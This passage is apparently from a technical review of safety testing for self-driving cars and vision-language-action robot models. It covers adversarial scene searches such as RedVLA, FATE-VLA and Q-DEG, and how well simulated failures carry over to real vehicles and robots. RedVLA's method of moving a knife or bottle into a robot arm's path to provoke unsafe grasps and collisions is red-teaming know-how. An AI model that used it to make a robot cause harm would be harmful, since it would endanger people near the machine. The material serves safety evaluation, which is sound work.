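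These estimates depend on realistic simulated traffic. In Part II, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is partly built in. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the simulated crashes resemble real ones.

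Part I also uses a surrogate that needs no training runs with the tested vehicle. For each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make, a program multiplies how often drivers make it by the chance that a human driver in the tested vehicle's place would crash as a result. The program adds up these products for each nearby vehicle, and the one with the highest total becomes the adversary. This choice may be poor if the tested system has weaknesses that people don't share, such as Autoware's unexpected stops in some roundabouts.

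Robot testers could use the same mathematics, but they lack the exposure data, so the main robot searches only look for failures.

### RedVLA: moving a hazard into the arm's path

Zhang and colleagues leave the instruction and the rest of a LIBERO scene unchanged and add one hazard. Their search, RedVLA, has five steps:

1. The robot performs the original task, and a program records the gripper's path.
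2. The program marks where the gripper closes, where it repeatedly moves up and down, and where it travels more than 5 cm within a second.
3. It puts the hazard in a place that suits the intended accident, such as a knife where the gripper closes or a bottle where the arm passes.
4. The robot performs the task again. If the unsafe event happens, the search ends.
5. Otherwise, the program moves the hazard 1 cm towards the arm's latest path, and the robot tries again.

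For a collision, the program moves the hazard from its position *p* towards *x*, the point where the gripper came closest to it. For a grasp, *x* is the nearest point where the gripper closed. The new position is

*p*(new) = *p* + 1 cm × (*x* − *p*) / ‖*x* − *p*‖.

If a step would make objects overlap, the program halves it. The program allows at most ten updates, so the hazard moves no more than 10 cm. The search needs only the arm's path, not access to the model's internals.

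The researchers tried 135 scenarios on six VLA models. The average attack success rate within ten updates was 64.9% for OpenVLA and between 89.9% and 95.5% for the other five. The rate was highest for π0.5, a newer model. Accidents that require two events in a certain order were harder to provoke, with success rates of 23% to 28% for OpenVLA and 70% to 98% for the others.

The researchers gave ten groups of scenarios equal weight in each average, so the 14 scenarios with ordered events make up 40% of it. If every scenario counted equally, OpenVLA's rate would be about 87%.

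Repeated attempts also raise the rates, because each update is another chance to produce an unsafe event. When Zhang and colleagues ran the finished scenes again on the same model, only 45.9% to 70.5% of single runs were unsafe, depending on the model. Before any updates, the initial placement caused an unsafe event in 38.7% to 57.0% of single runs. The updates added about 10 percentage points on average, including when the researchers ran the scenes on other models. Much of the method's success therefore comes from choosing a good initial placement and trying several times.

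In most of the unsafe runs, the robot still completed its task. These runs made up 36% to 64% of all runs. Attacks succeeded more often against more capable models. A likely reason is that the search puts the hazard where a competent robot arm will go, and a less capable one may never get there.

### FATE-VLA: learning where the robot fails

Kanwal and colleagues vary which of seven objects the robot must pick up, along with the object's position and orientation. Their method, FATE-VLA, spreads out its first tests by generating a set of random scenes, measuring how far each one is from the nearest scene already tested, and running the most distant. Once the tests have produced at least one success and one failure, FATE-VLA trains a surrogate on all the results and updates it after every run.

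One version of the method sorts the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. Another gives each candidate a score,

score = α × *p*(fail) + (1 − α) × *d*,

where *p*(fail) is the predicted chance of failure and *d* is the distance, scaled from 0 to 1. In a search of 200 runs, α rises steadily from near 0 to 0.85 at run 170. Suppose that scene A has a predicted failure chance of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, while scene B has 0.3 and 0.9. At run 100, α is 0.5, so B wins by 0.60 to 0.50. At run 170, A wins by 0.71 to 0.39. The search explores first and later concentrates on likely failures.

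The table shows the share of runs in which the robot failed to pick up the object. For each model, the last column gives the best of the several versions the researchers tried, which slightly overstates how well the method works.

| Model | Random scenes | Spread-out scenes | With failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
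| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Spreading the tests out added at most 1.5 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the predictor. GR00T failed almost twice as often although the model hadn't changed, so its failures must follow a pattern that a simple predictor can learn from the object and its position. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so a search could add little.

### Q-DEG: collecting different kinds of failure

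A search that only maximises failures may return the same weakness hundreds of times. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, a method that therefore rewards variety as well. Q-DEG changes 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the background and reflections, but it keeps the instruction the same. If the instruction mentions "the bowl next to the plate" and a new scene separates the two, a repair step moves them just far enough to make that description accurate again.

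Q-DEG sorts scenes by the model's internal representation at the start of a run. It compresses the thousand or more numbers in this representation to two, then divides the resulting plane into 100 × 100 cells, which form the archive. The compression keeps only about half of the variation, so it loses some differences that affect the model's behavior.

The robot tries each scene four times. The search maximises

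sum, over all filled cells, of the highest failure rate found in the cell.

A second scene in the same cell adds nothing unless it has a higher failure rate. If all four runs fail, the scene scores zero, so the only useful scores are 25%, 50% and 75%.

An optimiser called CMA-ES proposes the scenes. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers, draws eight scenes at a time, and shifts the distribution towards those with the best scores. To steer the optimiser towards new cells, Q-DEG scores each scene by its failure rate minus a threshold *t* for its cell. The threshold starts at zero, and each scene with a higher failure rate moves it a tenth of the way towards that rate. If every scene in a cell has a 75% failure rate, the first scores 0.75 and the eleventh scores 0.26. When the search stalls, it restarts from the scene with the highest failure rate in one of the filled cells.

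With 3,200 rollouts, Q-DEG can try 800 scenes. Zhao and colleagues compared it with random changes to the default scene and with a CMA-ES search that maximised only failures. They tested three VLA models, and all three methods found hundreds of scenes in which a model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied, as measured by an image-recognition network that was not used in the search. The failure-only search found about as many scenes as Q-DEG for two of the models, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. For π0.5, the strongest model, Q-DEG found more, and its varied scenes seem to have served as starting points for reaching rarer failures.

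The researchers then used the scenes to improve the models. From each scene with mixed results, they took the shortest successful run and trained the model to imitate it. They kept a fifth of the scenes for evaluation. The table shows π0.5's success rates.

| Evaluation scenes | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| From random changes | 77.4% | 88.1% |
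| From failure-only search | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| From Q-DEG | 38.0% | 81.8% |

π0.5 had serious weaknesses that its 98.4% success rate on the default tasks did not reveal. Fine-tuning repaired many of those that Q-DEG found, but had little effect on those found by the failure-only search. Fine-tuning also helped π0.5 more than the other models. For π0-FAST, it raised the success rate on Q-DEG's scenes only from 54.8% to 56.1%, and lowered the success rate on the default tasks from 96.8% to 89.6%.

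Even the 81.8% may be too high as a measure of robustness, because Q-DEG chose those scenes to expose the old model's weaknesses. Fine-tuning may have created new weaknesses, and finding them would require another search on the new model.

### Why these failure rates can't be compared

The three searches differ in what they change and in what they count as a failure.

| | RedVLA | FATE-VLA | Q-DEG |
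|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Position of one added hazard | Target object, its position and orientation | Object positions, camera, light, colours |
| Keeps fixed | Instruction and original scene | Pick-up task, camera and light | Instruction and set of objects |
| Failure | A chosen unsafe event | Robot doesn't lift the object | Robot doesn't complete the task |
| Search budget | Up to 10 updates per scenario | 200 runs | 3,200 runs |

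A robot that knocks over a bottle and then delivers the bowl fails in RedVLA but would succeed by Q-DEG's measure. The results are reversed for a robot that stops safely before reaching the bowl. A ranking would also be misleading. For example, OpenVLA has the lowest attack success rate of the six models in RedVLA but the highest failure rate of the four in FATE-VLA.

These figures also don't measure how often the robot fails in ordinary use, because the searches favour scenes where it does badly. Even for cars, that rate is hard to measure without long road tests. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to shorten the road tests that measure a system's average risk in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, and found none that could fully replace driving in real traffic.

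Importance weights can't turn the published robot results into failure rates, because *P* is unknown for scenes such as a knife on the rim of a bowl. FATE-VLA also always runs the candidate with the best score, so scenes that could never score best have a *q* of zero, and no weight can make up for the failures missed there. A tester who wants a failure rate should draw a separate set of tests at random and use the search results only to decide which situations to include more often.

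### Must a failing scene be solvable?

Researchers often count a failure only if the system could have succeeded in that scene, because otherwise the search may fill up with impossible tests. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the full range of their 25 parameters, most were so strange that the robot always failed. Of about 800 scenes, none gave mixed results for π0-FAST, 29 did for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 did for π0.5.

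Solvable scenes also seem to be better for training. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a driving policy reached a target crash rate in 27.1% fewer training steps when the dangerous scenes were solvable. The final crash rate was 14.8%, compared with 16.0% for unrestricted scenes, but results varied so widely between repetitions that this difference is only weak evidence of a benefit.

For safety tests, however, the requirement is too strict if "solvable" means that the robot can complete its task. Suppose a person rests a hand on the mug and leaves it there. The robot can't fetch the mug without touching the hand, but it can wait. This is a good safety test, but a search that requires task success would discard it. In driving, a test is solvable if the vehicle could have avoided the collision, even if it couldn't have finished the trip.

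RedVLA mixes the two ideas. Its formal definition requires that the task remain possible. Zhang and colleagues check the initial placement, then assume that moving only the hazard keeps the task possible. But their list of hazards includes target objects that they move out of the arm's reach, which makes the task impossible. In one group of scenarios, where the danger is a drink or a mug on a hot stove, none of the six models completed the task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models going for the hazard instead of the right object. An impossible task can still be a fair safety test. A robot that can't reach its target should stop, and one that keeps pressing on the table with more than 100 N has failed.

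Q-DEG's rule depends on the ability of the tested robot, not on whether the scene is solvable. If a robot has a 10% chance of succeeding in a scene, there is about a 66% chance that all four runs will fail and the scene will score zero. The rule is reasonable for collecting successful runs to imitate, but in a safety test it would remove some of the scenes where the robot is most dangerous.

Even an unavoidable collision can be worth testing. Part II excludes a scenario as infeasible if avoiding a crash would take harder braking than human drivers managed in the recorded traffic. But the vehicle may have caused the situation itself, for instance by staying in another driver's blind spot, which Part I counts as unsafe behaviour. A robot arm may be unable to avoid a hand that suddenly moves towards it, but it can approach slowly enough that the contact doesn't hurt. A better requirement for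 a robot scenario is therefore that some behaviour, including waiting or refusing, would have kept the harm within the stated limit.

Testers can check whether a safe behaviour exists in each failing scene by having a person steer the simulated arm through it. One safe run proves that it does, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because someone more skilled might succeed. At two minutes per scene, checking all 135 of RedVLA's scenarios once would take four and a half hours.

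## Whether failures found in driving simulation occur on real vehicles

Some failures found by searching in a simulator would also happen to a real vehicle, while others come from errors in the simulated sensors, physics or traffic. The search also misses any real failure that the simulator cannot reproduce.

A false alarm is a failure in simulation that doesn't recur in the matching real test. False confidence is the opposite error, in which a scenario passes in simulation but fails in reality. In their 2026 survey of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that false alarms lead to needless investigation and retesting, while false confidence leaves real failures undetected.

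| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| Passes in simulation | False confidence | Confirmed pass |

Testers who repeat only the simulated failures on a real vehicle learn whether those failures also occur in reality, but not how often scenarios that pass in simulation would fail. Passing scenarios usually far outnumber failing ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 simulated scenarios fail, and that all 20 also fail in reality. If just 2% of the other 980 would fail in reality too, the simulator has missed about as many real failures as it found.

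### A pedestrian who hesitates

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, collected evidence for both rows. They built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and ran the same scenario in the copy and on the site. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving system, so the results describe very old software.

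In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and walks on. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 m before stopping, and waits 1 to 3 seconds. The safety rule, written in temporal logic, requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

The researchers simulated 1,294 random combinations of these three values, and 2% broke the rule. They picked seven cases by hand to test on the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed but were close to failing cases (M1 to M3), and two had passed and were surrounded by other passing cases (S1 and S2). The researchers avoided a group of failures with long starting delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

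On the track, a motor pulled a dummy across the road. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on the runs, which took 10 to 15 minutes each. The table gives the smallest distance between the two centres, with violations of the rule in bold.

| Case | Simulation | Track runs |
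|---|---|---|
| F1 | **2.23 m** | **2.06 m (collision)**, **2.24 m**, 4.02 m, 6.19 m |
| F2 | **1.91 m** | **2.44 m**, 3.24 m, **1.58 m**, **2.24 m** |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 m, 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 8.01 m, 14.38 m, 8.05 m, 8.48 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | **1.94 m**, 6.36 m, 5.73 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 m, 8.50 m, 7.85 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 m, 9.00 m |

Five of the eight runs of cases that failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 runs of cases that passed were safe (93.3%). Both percentages are very uncertain because there were so few runs. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 91% for the unsafe runs and 68% to nearly 100% for the safe ones. The rate for simulated failures in general is even more uncertain, because the eight runs repeated only two cases, both hand-picked.

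The two failing cases also show that it is hard to establish that a simulated failure is a false alarm. F1 and F2 both failed in real runs, but three of their eight runs were safe, so a tester who had driven F1 only once could easily have dismissed it as a simulator error. If a failure occurs in 10% of real runs, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take five to seven hours on this track.

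The most worrying result is the first run of M3, in which the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian but the real one came within 1.94 m. Fremont and colleagues describe this as a very near miss. In the other two runs of M3, the distance was within about half a metre of the simulated value. The simulated margin did not predict the near miss, since it was larger for M3 than for S1. The only warning sign was that scenarios with similar parameters had failed. One near miss is weak evidence, but it is a reason to track-test some passing cases whose parameters are similar to those of failing ones. Track tests should also include a few randomly chosen passing cases, since S1 came within 29 cm of breaking the rule.

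Centre distance is an imprecise measure of how close a run came to a collision, because the car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre but its side is only 0.95 m away. The collision happened at a centre distance of 2.06 m, while another run reached 1.58 m without contact. Some of the "unsafe" runs were therefore not near-collisions.

Identical cases gave very different distances on the track, from 3.40 to 14.38 m for M2. Imprecise timing of the dummy and GPS errors in the car's starting position may explain part of this variation. To exclude such causes, the researchers measured what the car and dummy actually did in four runs and simulated each run five times with the measured values. They then calculated the largest deviation between the real and simulated paths, counting an error of one metre or one second as 1. This deviation averaged 5 to 11, depending on the run. The simulated car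 turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

Even the five identical simulations differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The researchers concluded that their simulator was good enough to suggest track tests but too inaccurate to guarantee anything about the real car.

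They also replayed the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. In four of them, Apollo's planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision.

### Four ways to test the same small car

Fremont and colleagues could measure the gap between simulation and track but could not separate its sources. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did so by adding two intermediate kinds of test:

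- In software-only tests, the car, its sensors and its surroundings are all simulated.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car moves, but the driving system receives simulated sensor data.
- In mixed-reality tests, the car moves and uses its real sensors, and software inserts virtual objects into their data.
- In real tests, everything is physical.

The car was a Donkey Car, a small hobby platform common in research, and it drove on indoor tracks a few metres across. It had to stay in its lane and avoid two stationary obstacles. The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other had separate modules for perception, planning and control, and detected obstacles with a depth sensor. Both passed every run with easily visible obstacles. The table shows the failures (collisions or lane departures) in the harder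 tests.

| System and test | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

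The software-only tests produced both false alarms and missed failures for the same camera network. At the bend, all five failures were false alarms. In the unfamiliar room, the network passed every simulated run and failed every real one. A tester therefore can't correct for this simulator by assuming it is always too strict or always too lenient.

Simulated images probably explain both errors. The network had learned from real camera images of the first room, which looked quite different from the simulated ones. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images scored 0.21 against the real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. In the second room, the real background was unfamiliar to the network, but the simulated version apparently hid this change.

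The simulated car also moved incorrectly. Given the same commands as the real car, it travelled 30% too far, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests almost eliminated these errors, yet the camera network still failed all five runs at the bend. It stopped failing only when the researchers also replaced the simulated images with real ones. For the modular system, they bypassed perception by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, and the average difference between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. In these tests, perception errors mattered more than errors in the car's movement.

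This doesn't contradict the earlier track results, where planning was the most common cause of unsafe behaviour. A planning error that occurs in both simulation and reality causes a failure but no gap between the two.

Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every test, but the samples are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%. The virtual objects also matched the real ones less closely at the edges of the camera's view. With two obstacles side by side, the overlap between their real and virtual outlines fell from 75% at 40 cm to 29% at 160 cm. Tests on a full-size car would need virtual objects that match real ones at much greater distances.

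The researchers also state that the small car, the simple tracks and a simulator that isn't fully photorealistic may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, but to a different degree. None of these scenarios included a moving person, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether simulated pedestrians behave realistically enough.

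### Similar images and similar verdicts

Most research doesn't follow an error from the sensors to the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies of the reality gap from 4,195 publications and sorted their measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes.

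Of the studies surveyed, 179 propose a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Making simulated images more realistic may be useful, but it may not change how the vehicle drives. Conversely, a tiny timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the vehicle brakes at the last moment. Even several kinds of measurement together don't prove that one error caused another. The survey therefore recommends collecting matched simulated and real runs and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail in simulation and on the real vehicle.

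Checking a failure in a second simulator is cheaper than testing it on a real vehicle, but it doesn't replace the real test. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) learns to predict when a fast, simple simulator will give the same verdict as a slower, more detailed one. This saves computing time, but both simulators could still be wrong about the real vehicle.

A single agreement rate can also hide the errors that matter. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) tested systems that report what a camera image shows inside a car, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Like many robots, these systems use vision-language models. The researchers ran a search that varied the people, objects and lighting in rendered images to find mistakes. They then rebuilt 53 of the scenes, including passes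 and failures, in a real car with three volunteers and a doll in place of a baby.

Human judges agreed that every photograph showed the same scene as its rendered counterpart. The tested system, a BMW prototype, assessed 12 features per scene. In 89% of cases, it was either right about both images or wrong about both. Its accuracy differed between the two images in about 2% of cases for features such as the driver's expression, but more often for suitcases partly hidden behind the front seats and for seat belts worn over black shirts.

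Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues conclude that the simulated failures largely recur in reality. That may be true, but the 89% agreement rate doesn't establish it, because it includes features that the system judged correctly both times. If the system misjudged 10% of the features in the rendered images and none in the photographs, the agreement rate would be 90% even though no failure had recurred. The relevant figure is the share of features misjudged in the rendered images that the system also misjudged in the photographs. The test also used only still images from one car model, so it didn't measure errors that build up as a vehicle moves.

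### How companies use simulators

The testing experts interviewed by Song and colleagues judged whether a simulator was adequate for a particular purpose, rather than looking for one realistic enough for everything. A simple simulator may be fine for testing how a vehicle plans a lane change but unsuitable for testing whether it recognises a pedestrian in deep shadow. The experts described perception as particularly hard to test, because lighting, reflections and materials are difficult to simulate and perception errors carry over into planning.

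One tester also described critical real-world failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to trigger again under identical conditions. The interviews produced no general solution. The nine interviewees were describing their own work, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts, so other companies may do better or worse.

One of the experts described a difference between simulation and real vehicles that a more realistic simulator would not remove. Engineers often convert and compress a trained model so that it runs fast enough on the vehicle's computer, and the converted model can behave differently from the original. They therefore have to repeat the simulated tests with the converted model.

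## Whether failures found in simulation occur on real robots

Robotics researchers also compare simulated runs with real ones, but usually to find the best of several models. A red-teamer needs to know whether a robot that grabs a knife in the simulator would also grab it in a real kitchen. A simulator can be accurate enough for choosing a model and still predict individual failures poorly.

### Ranking, success rates and recurrence

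Researchers make three easily confused claims about simulators. The ranking claim is that models that do better in simulation also do better in reality. The rate claim is that a model that succeeds in 70% of simulated runs also succeeds in about 70% of real ones. The recurrence claim is that the particular scenes in which a robot fails in simulation also make it fail on hardware. Red teaming depends mostly on the recurrence claim, but most published evidence is about ranking.

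The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If model *i* has the success rate *S*ᵢ in simulation and *R*ᵢ in reality, and *S̄* and *R̄* are the averages over all models, then

*r* = sum of (*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / √[sum of (*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)² × sum of (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)²].

The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if there is no linear relationship. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses. The correlation falls if the relationship is curved, even when the simulator puts every model in the right order. And when all the models are about equally good, small chance differences in the real trials can change it drastically.

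They therefore proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of models,

*V*(*i*, *j*) = |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| if the simulator puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

For each model, the tester finds the largest *V* between it and any other model, then averages these values over all models. Zero is the best score. The penalty for ranking two models in the wrong order is small if they differ by 2 percentage points in reality and large if they differ by 40.

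The table shows two invented simulators and three invented models.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Model C | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |

Simulator X has perfect scores on both measures, but every success rate it produces is half the real robot's. Simulator Y does not rank models B and C correctly, but its success rates are off by only 9 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for X. X is therefore better for choosing between models, and Y is better for estimating how often model A fails.

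Neither simulator's scores show whether the failures found in simulation recur on real robots. Suppose that a model fails in 20 of 100 scenes in simulation and in 20 of the same 100 scenes in reality. The rates match, but the failing scenes could be completely different. Even if simulated and real failures were independent, about four scenes would fail in both by chance, and a tester could report that 20% of the simulated failures recurred. A recurrence rate is therefore informative only when compared with the real failure rate in scenes that the robot passed in simulation. This comparison matters most when a robot fails in nearly all real scenes, because almost any simulated failure will then recur, even if the simulator can't predict which scenes will fail.

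### Simulators for comparing models

Li and colleagues designed their simulator, SIMPLER, for robots that had learned from real demonstrations. Because an exact digital copy of a room takes a lot of work, they aimed only for enough realism to rank the models in the same order as real tests would. They sent recorded commands to the simulated arm and adjusted its stiffness and damping until it followed the recorded path. They also put photographs of the real setting behind the simulated objects and copied textures from real images. In about 1,500 runs with two types of robot, simulated and real performance correlated strongly. Li and colleagues state that they were not trying to reproduce a robot's behaviour one to one, so their result is not evidence that particular failures found in simulation recur on real robots.

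SIMPLER did much worse in a later comparison that used newer models. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five VLA models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 runs in three simulators and 1,115 on a real arm. The tests varied the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instruction, and the object to be moved. The table gives averages over these changes, except that SIMPLER had no tests with new objects. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the models' ranks, so it ignores the size of the differences.

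| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked the five models in the same order as the real-robot tests when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the appearance changed.

These results don't prove that the 2024 findings were wrong, since the models, tasks and robot were different. They are also less precise than they look. With only five models, a random ranking would have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Each model made five runs on the real arm per task and kind of change, or 45 runs per kind of change over the nine tasks. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the ranking on the real arm may also be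 partly wrong.

The results on which changes hurt the robots most are more useful for red teaming. The researchers scored each kind of change for each model, from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful), and averaged the scores over the models.

| Kind of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
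| New object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A tester looking for failures in VLA-Arena would spend most of the effort on layouts and might conclude that unfamiliar objects are fairly harmless, although they caused the most trouble on the real arm. REALM ranks the factors correctly by how much trouble they cause, but exaggerates the effect of wording.

The researchers also replaced a banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a cucumber, and briefly retrained the models on each. The success rates changed, but the order of the models did not. A ranking can therefore stay the same even when individual runs turn out differently. This is one reason why a simulator that ranks models correctly provides only weak evidence that a particular failure will recur on a real robot.

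Training the models on a few demonstrations from the simulator made REALM more accurate. With 10 demonstrations per task, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875. With 20, REALM became worse than before at showing which changes hurt performance most, probably because the models had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks. Even a little of this training is risky for red-teaming because it changes the model under test, so some of the original model's failures may disappear in simulation but remain on the robot.

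### Predictions from generated video

Physics simulators need a digital model of every object, so testing unusual hazards takes a lot of work. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) instead used Google's video generator Veo 2. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would show, given an image of the scene and the robot's next planned positions. The VLA model receives these images and outputs the robot's next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

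The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, using eight checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the generated videos ranked the checkpoints well. Predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with real ones but were too low.

When predicted success rates are lower than real ones, some of the predicted failures cannot recur on the real robot. If a robot fails in 40 of 100 generated scenes but only in 20 of the matching real ones, at least 20 of the generated failures are false alarms. Some of these probably come from errors in the generated video. In one example, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another one, and the researchers report that contact with small objects is particularly hard to generate. An invented object could make a safe robot look dangerous or hide a real hazard.

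To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers used an image editor to change the first picture, adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the checkpoint that did best in familiar scenes, the predicted and real success rates under these four changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Both figures come from one checkpoint, and with only four points, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time. The MMRV of 0.06 also shows that the ranking wasn't perfect. If exactly one pair was in the wrong order, its real success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

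The videos also suggested why the robot failed. When the instruction named an unfamiliar object, such as a pink brush, the robot often went for a familiar one instead, such as a banana. Engineers can act on this pattern more easily than on a success rate.

### Predictions from a single picture

It is possible to predict failures without simulating any movement. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edited the first image of each run, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person near the table. They then compared the robot model's internal representation of the edited image with its representations of ordinary training images. If the distance exceeded a threshold, they counted the image as abnormal. The predicted success rate is

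*R*(predicted) = 1 − (abnormal images) / (all edited images).

They set the threshold so that the formula gives the right answer under normal conditions. Their two models succeeded in about 65% of normal runs, so the threshold had to classify about 35% of normal images as abnormal.

The researchers checked the predictions for 12 changed conditions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm. The Spearman correlation between predicted and real rankings was 0.8 for one model and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by 10 and 19 percentage points on average. With only about 20 real trials per condition, chance could explain much of that error.

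Changing the table's height by a few centimetres reduced one model's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the table would matter more, which would have been hard to guess. A tester could use it to screen hundreds of conditions and test only the worst ones on hardware.

But the method detects abnormal images without predicting where the arm goes, so it can't distinguish a robot that misses a block from one that hits a hand. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier mug. More realistic editing might not help much. When they used photographs of the actual changed conditions, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, though they had only about a fifth as many images. Both models were also trained only to grasp objects,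 and neither took instructions in words.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Testers can use an inaccurate simulator to estimate a real success rate if they measure its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, draw a large number of scenes at random and simulate all of them. They choose a small random subset and run those scenes on the real robot too. If *n* scenes have both kinds of run and *N* have only a simulated one, the estimate is

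*μ* = (1 / (*n* + *N*)) × sum of *f*ᵢ over all scenes + (1 / *n*) × sum of (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) over the paired scenes,

where *f*ᵢ is the simulated score and *Y*ᵢ the real one. The second part is the average amount by which reality differs from the simulation. If the simulator is always 10 points too pessimistic, this part adds the 10 points back. On average the simulated scores cancel out and the real average remains, however bad the simulator is.

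In one experiment, a robot had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on about 120 other objects. It received partial credit, such as 0.5 for grasping the object without finishing the task. On 60 objects tested both in simulation and on the real robot, the average score was 0.188 in simulation and 0.246 in reality, a difference of 0.058. Adding this difference to the average of 0.175 over all 760 simulated objects gives an estimated real average of 0.233.

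That is close to the 0.246 from the real trials alone, but the extra simulations made the estimate more precise. The real scores had a variance of 0.104, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of only 0.054, so 60 trials determine the average difference more precisely than the average score. The 90% confidence interval became 14% narrower, which saved about a quarter of the hardware trials. For a version of π0 trained on several objects, the saving was about a fifth.

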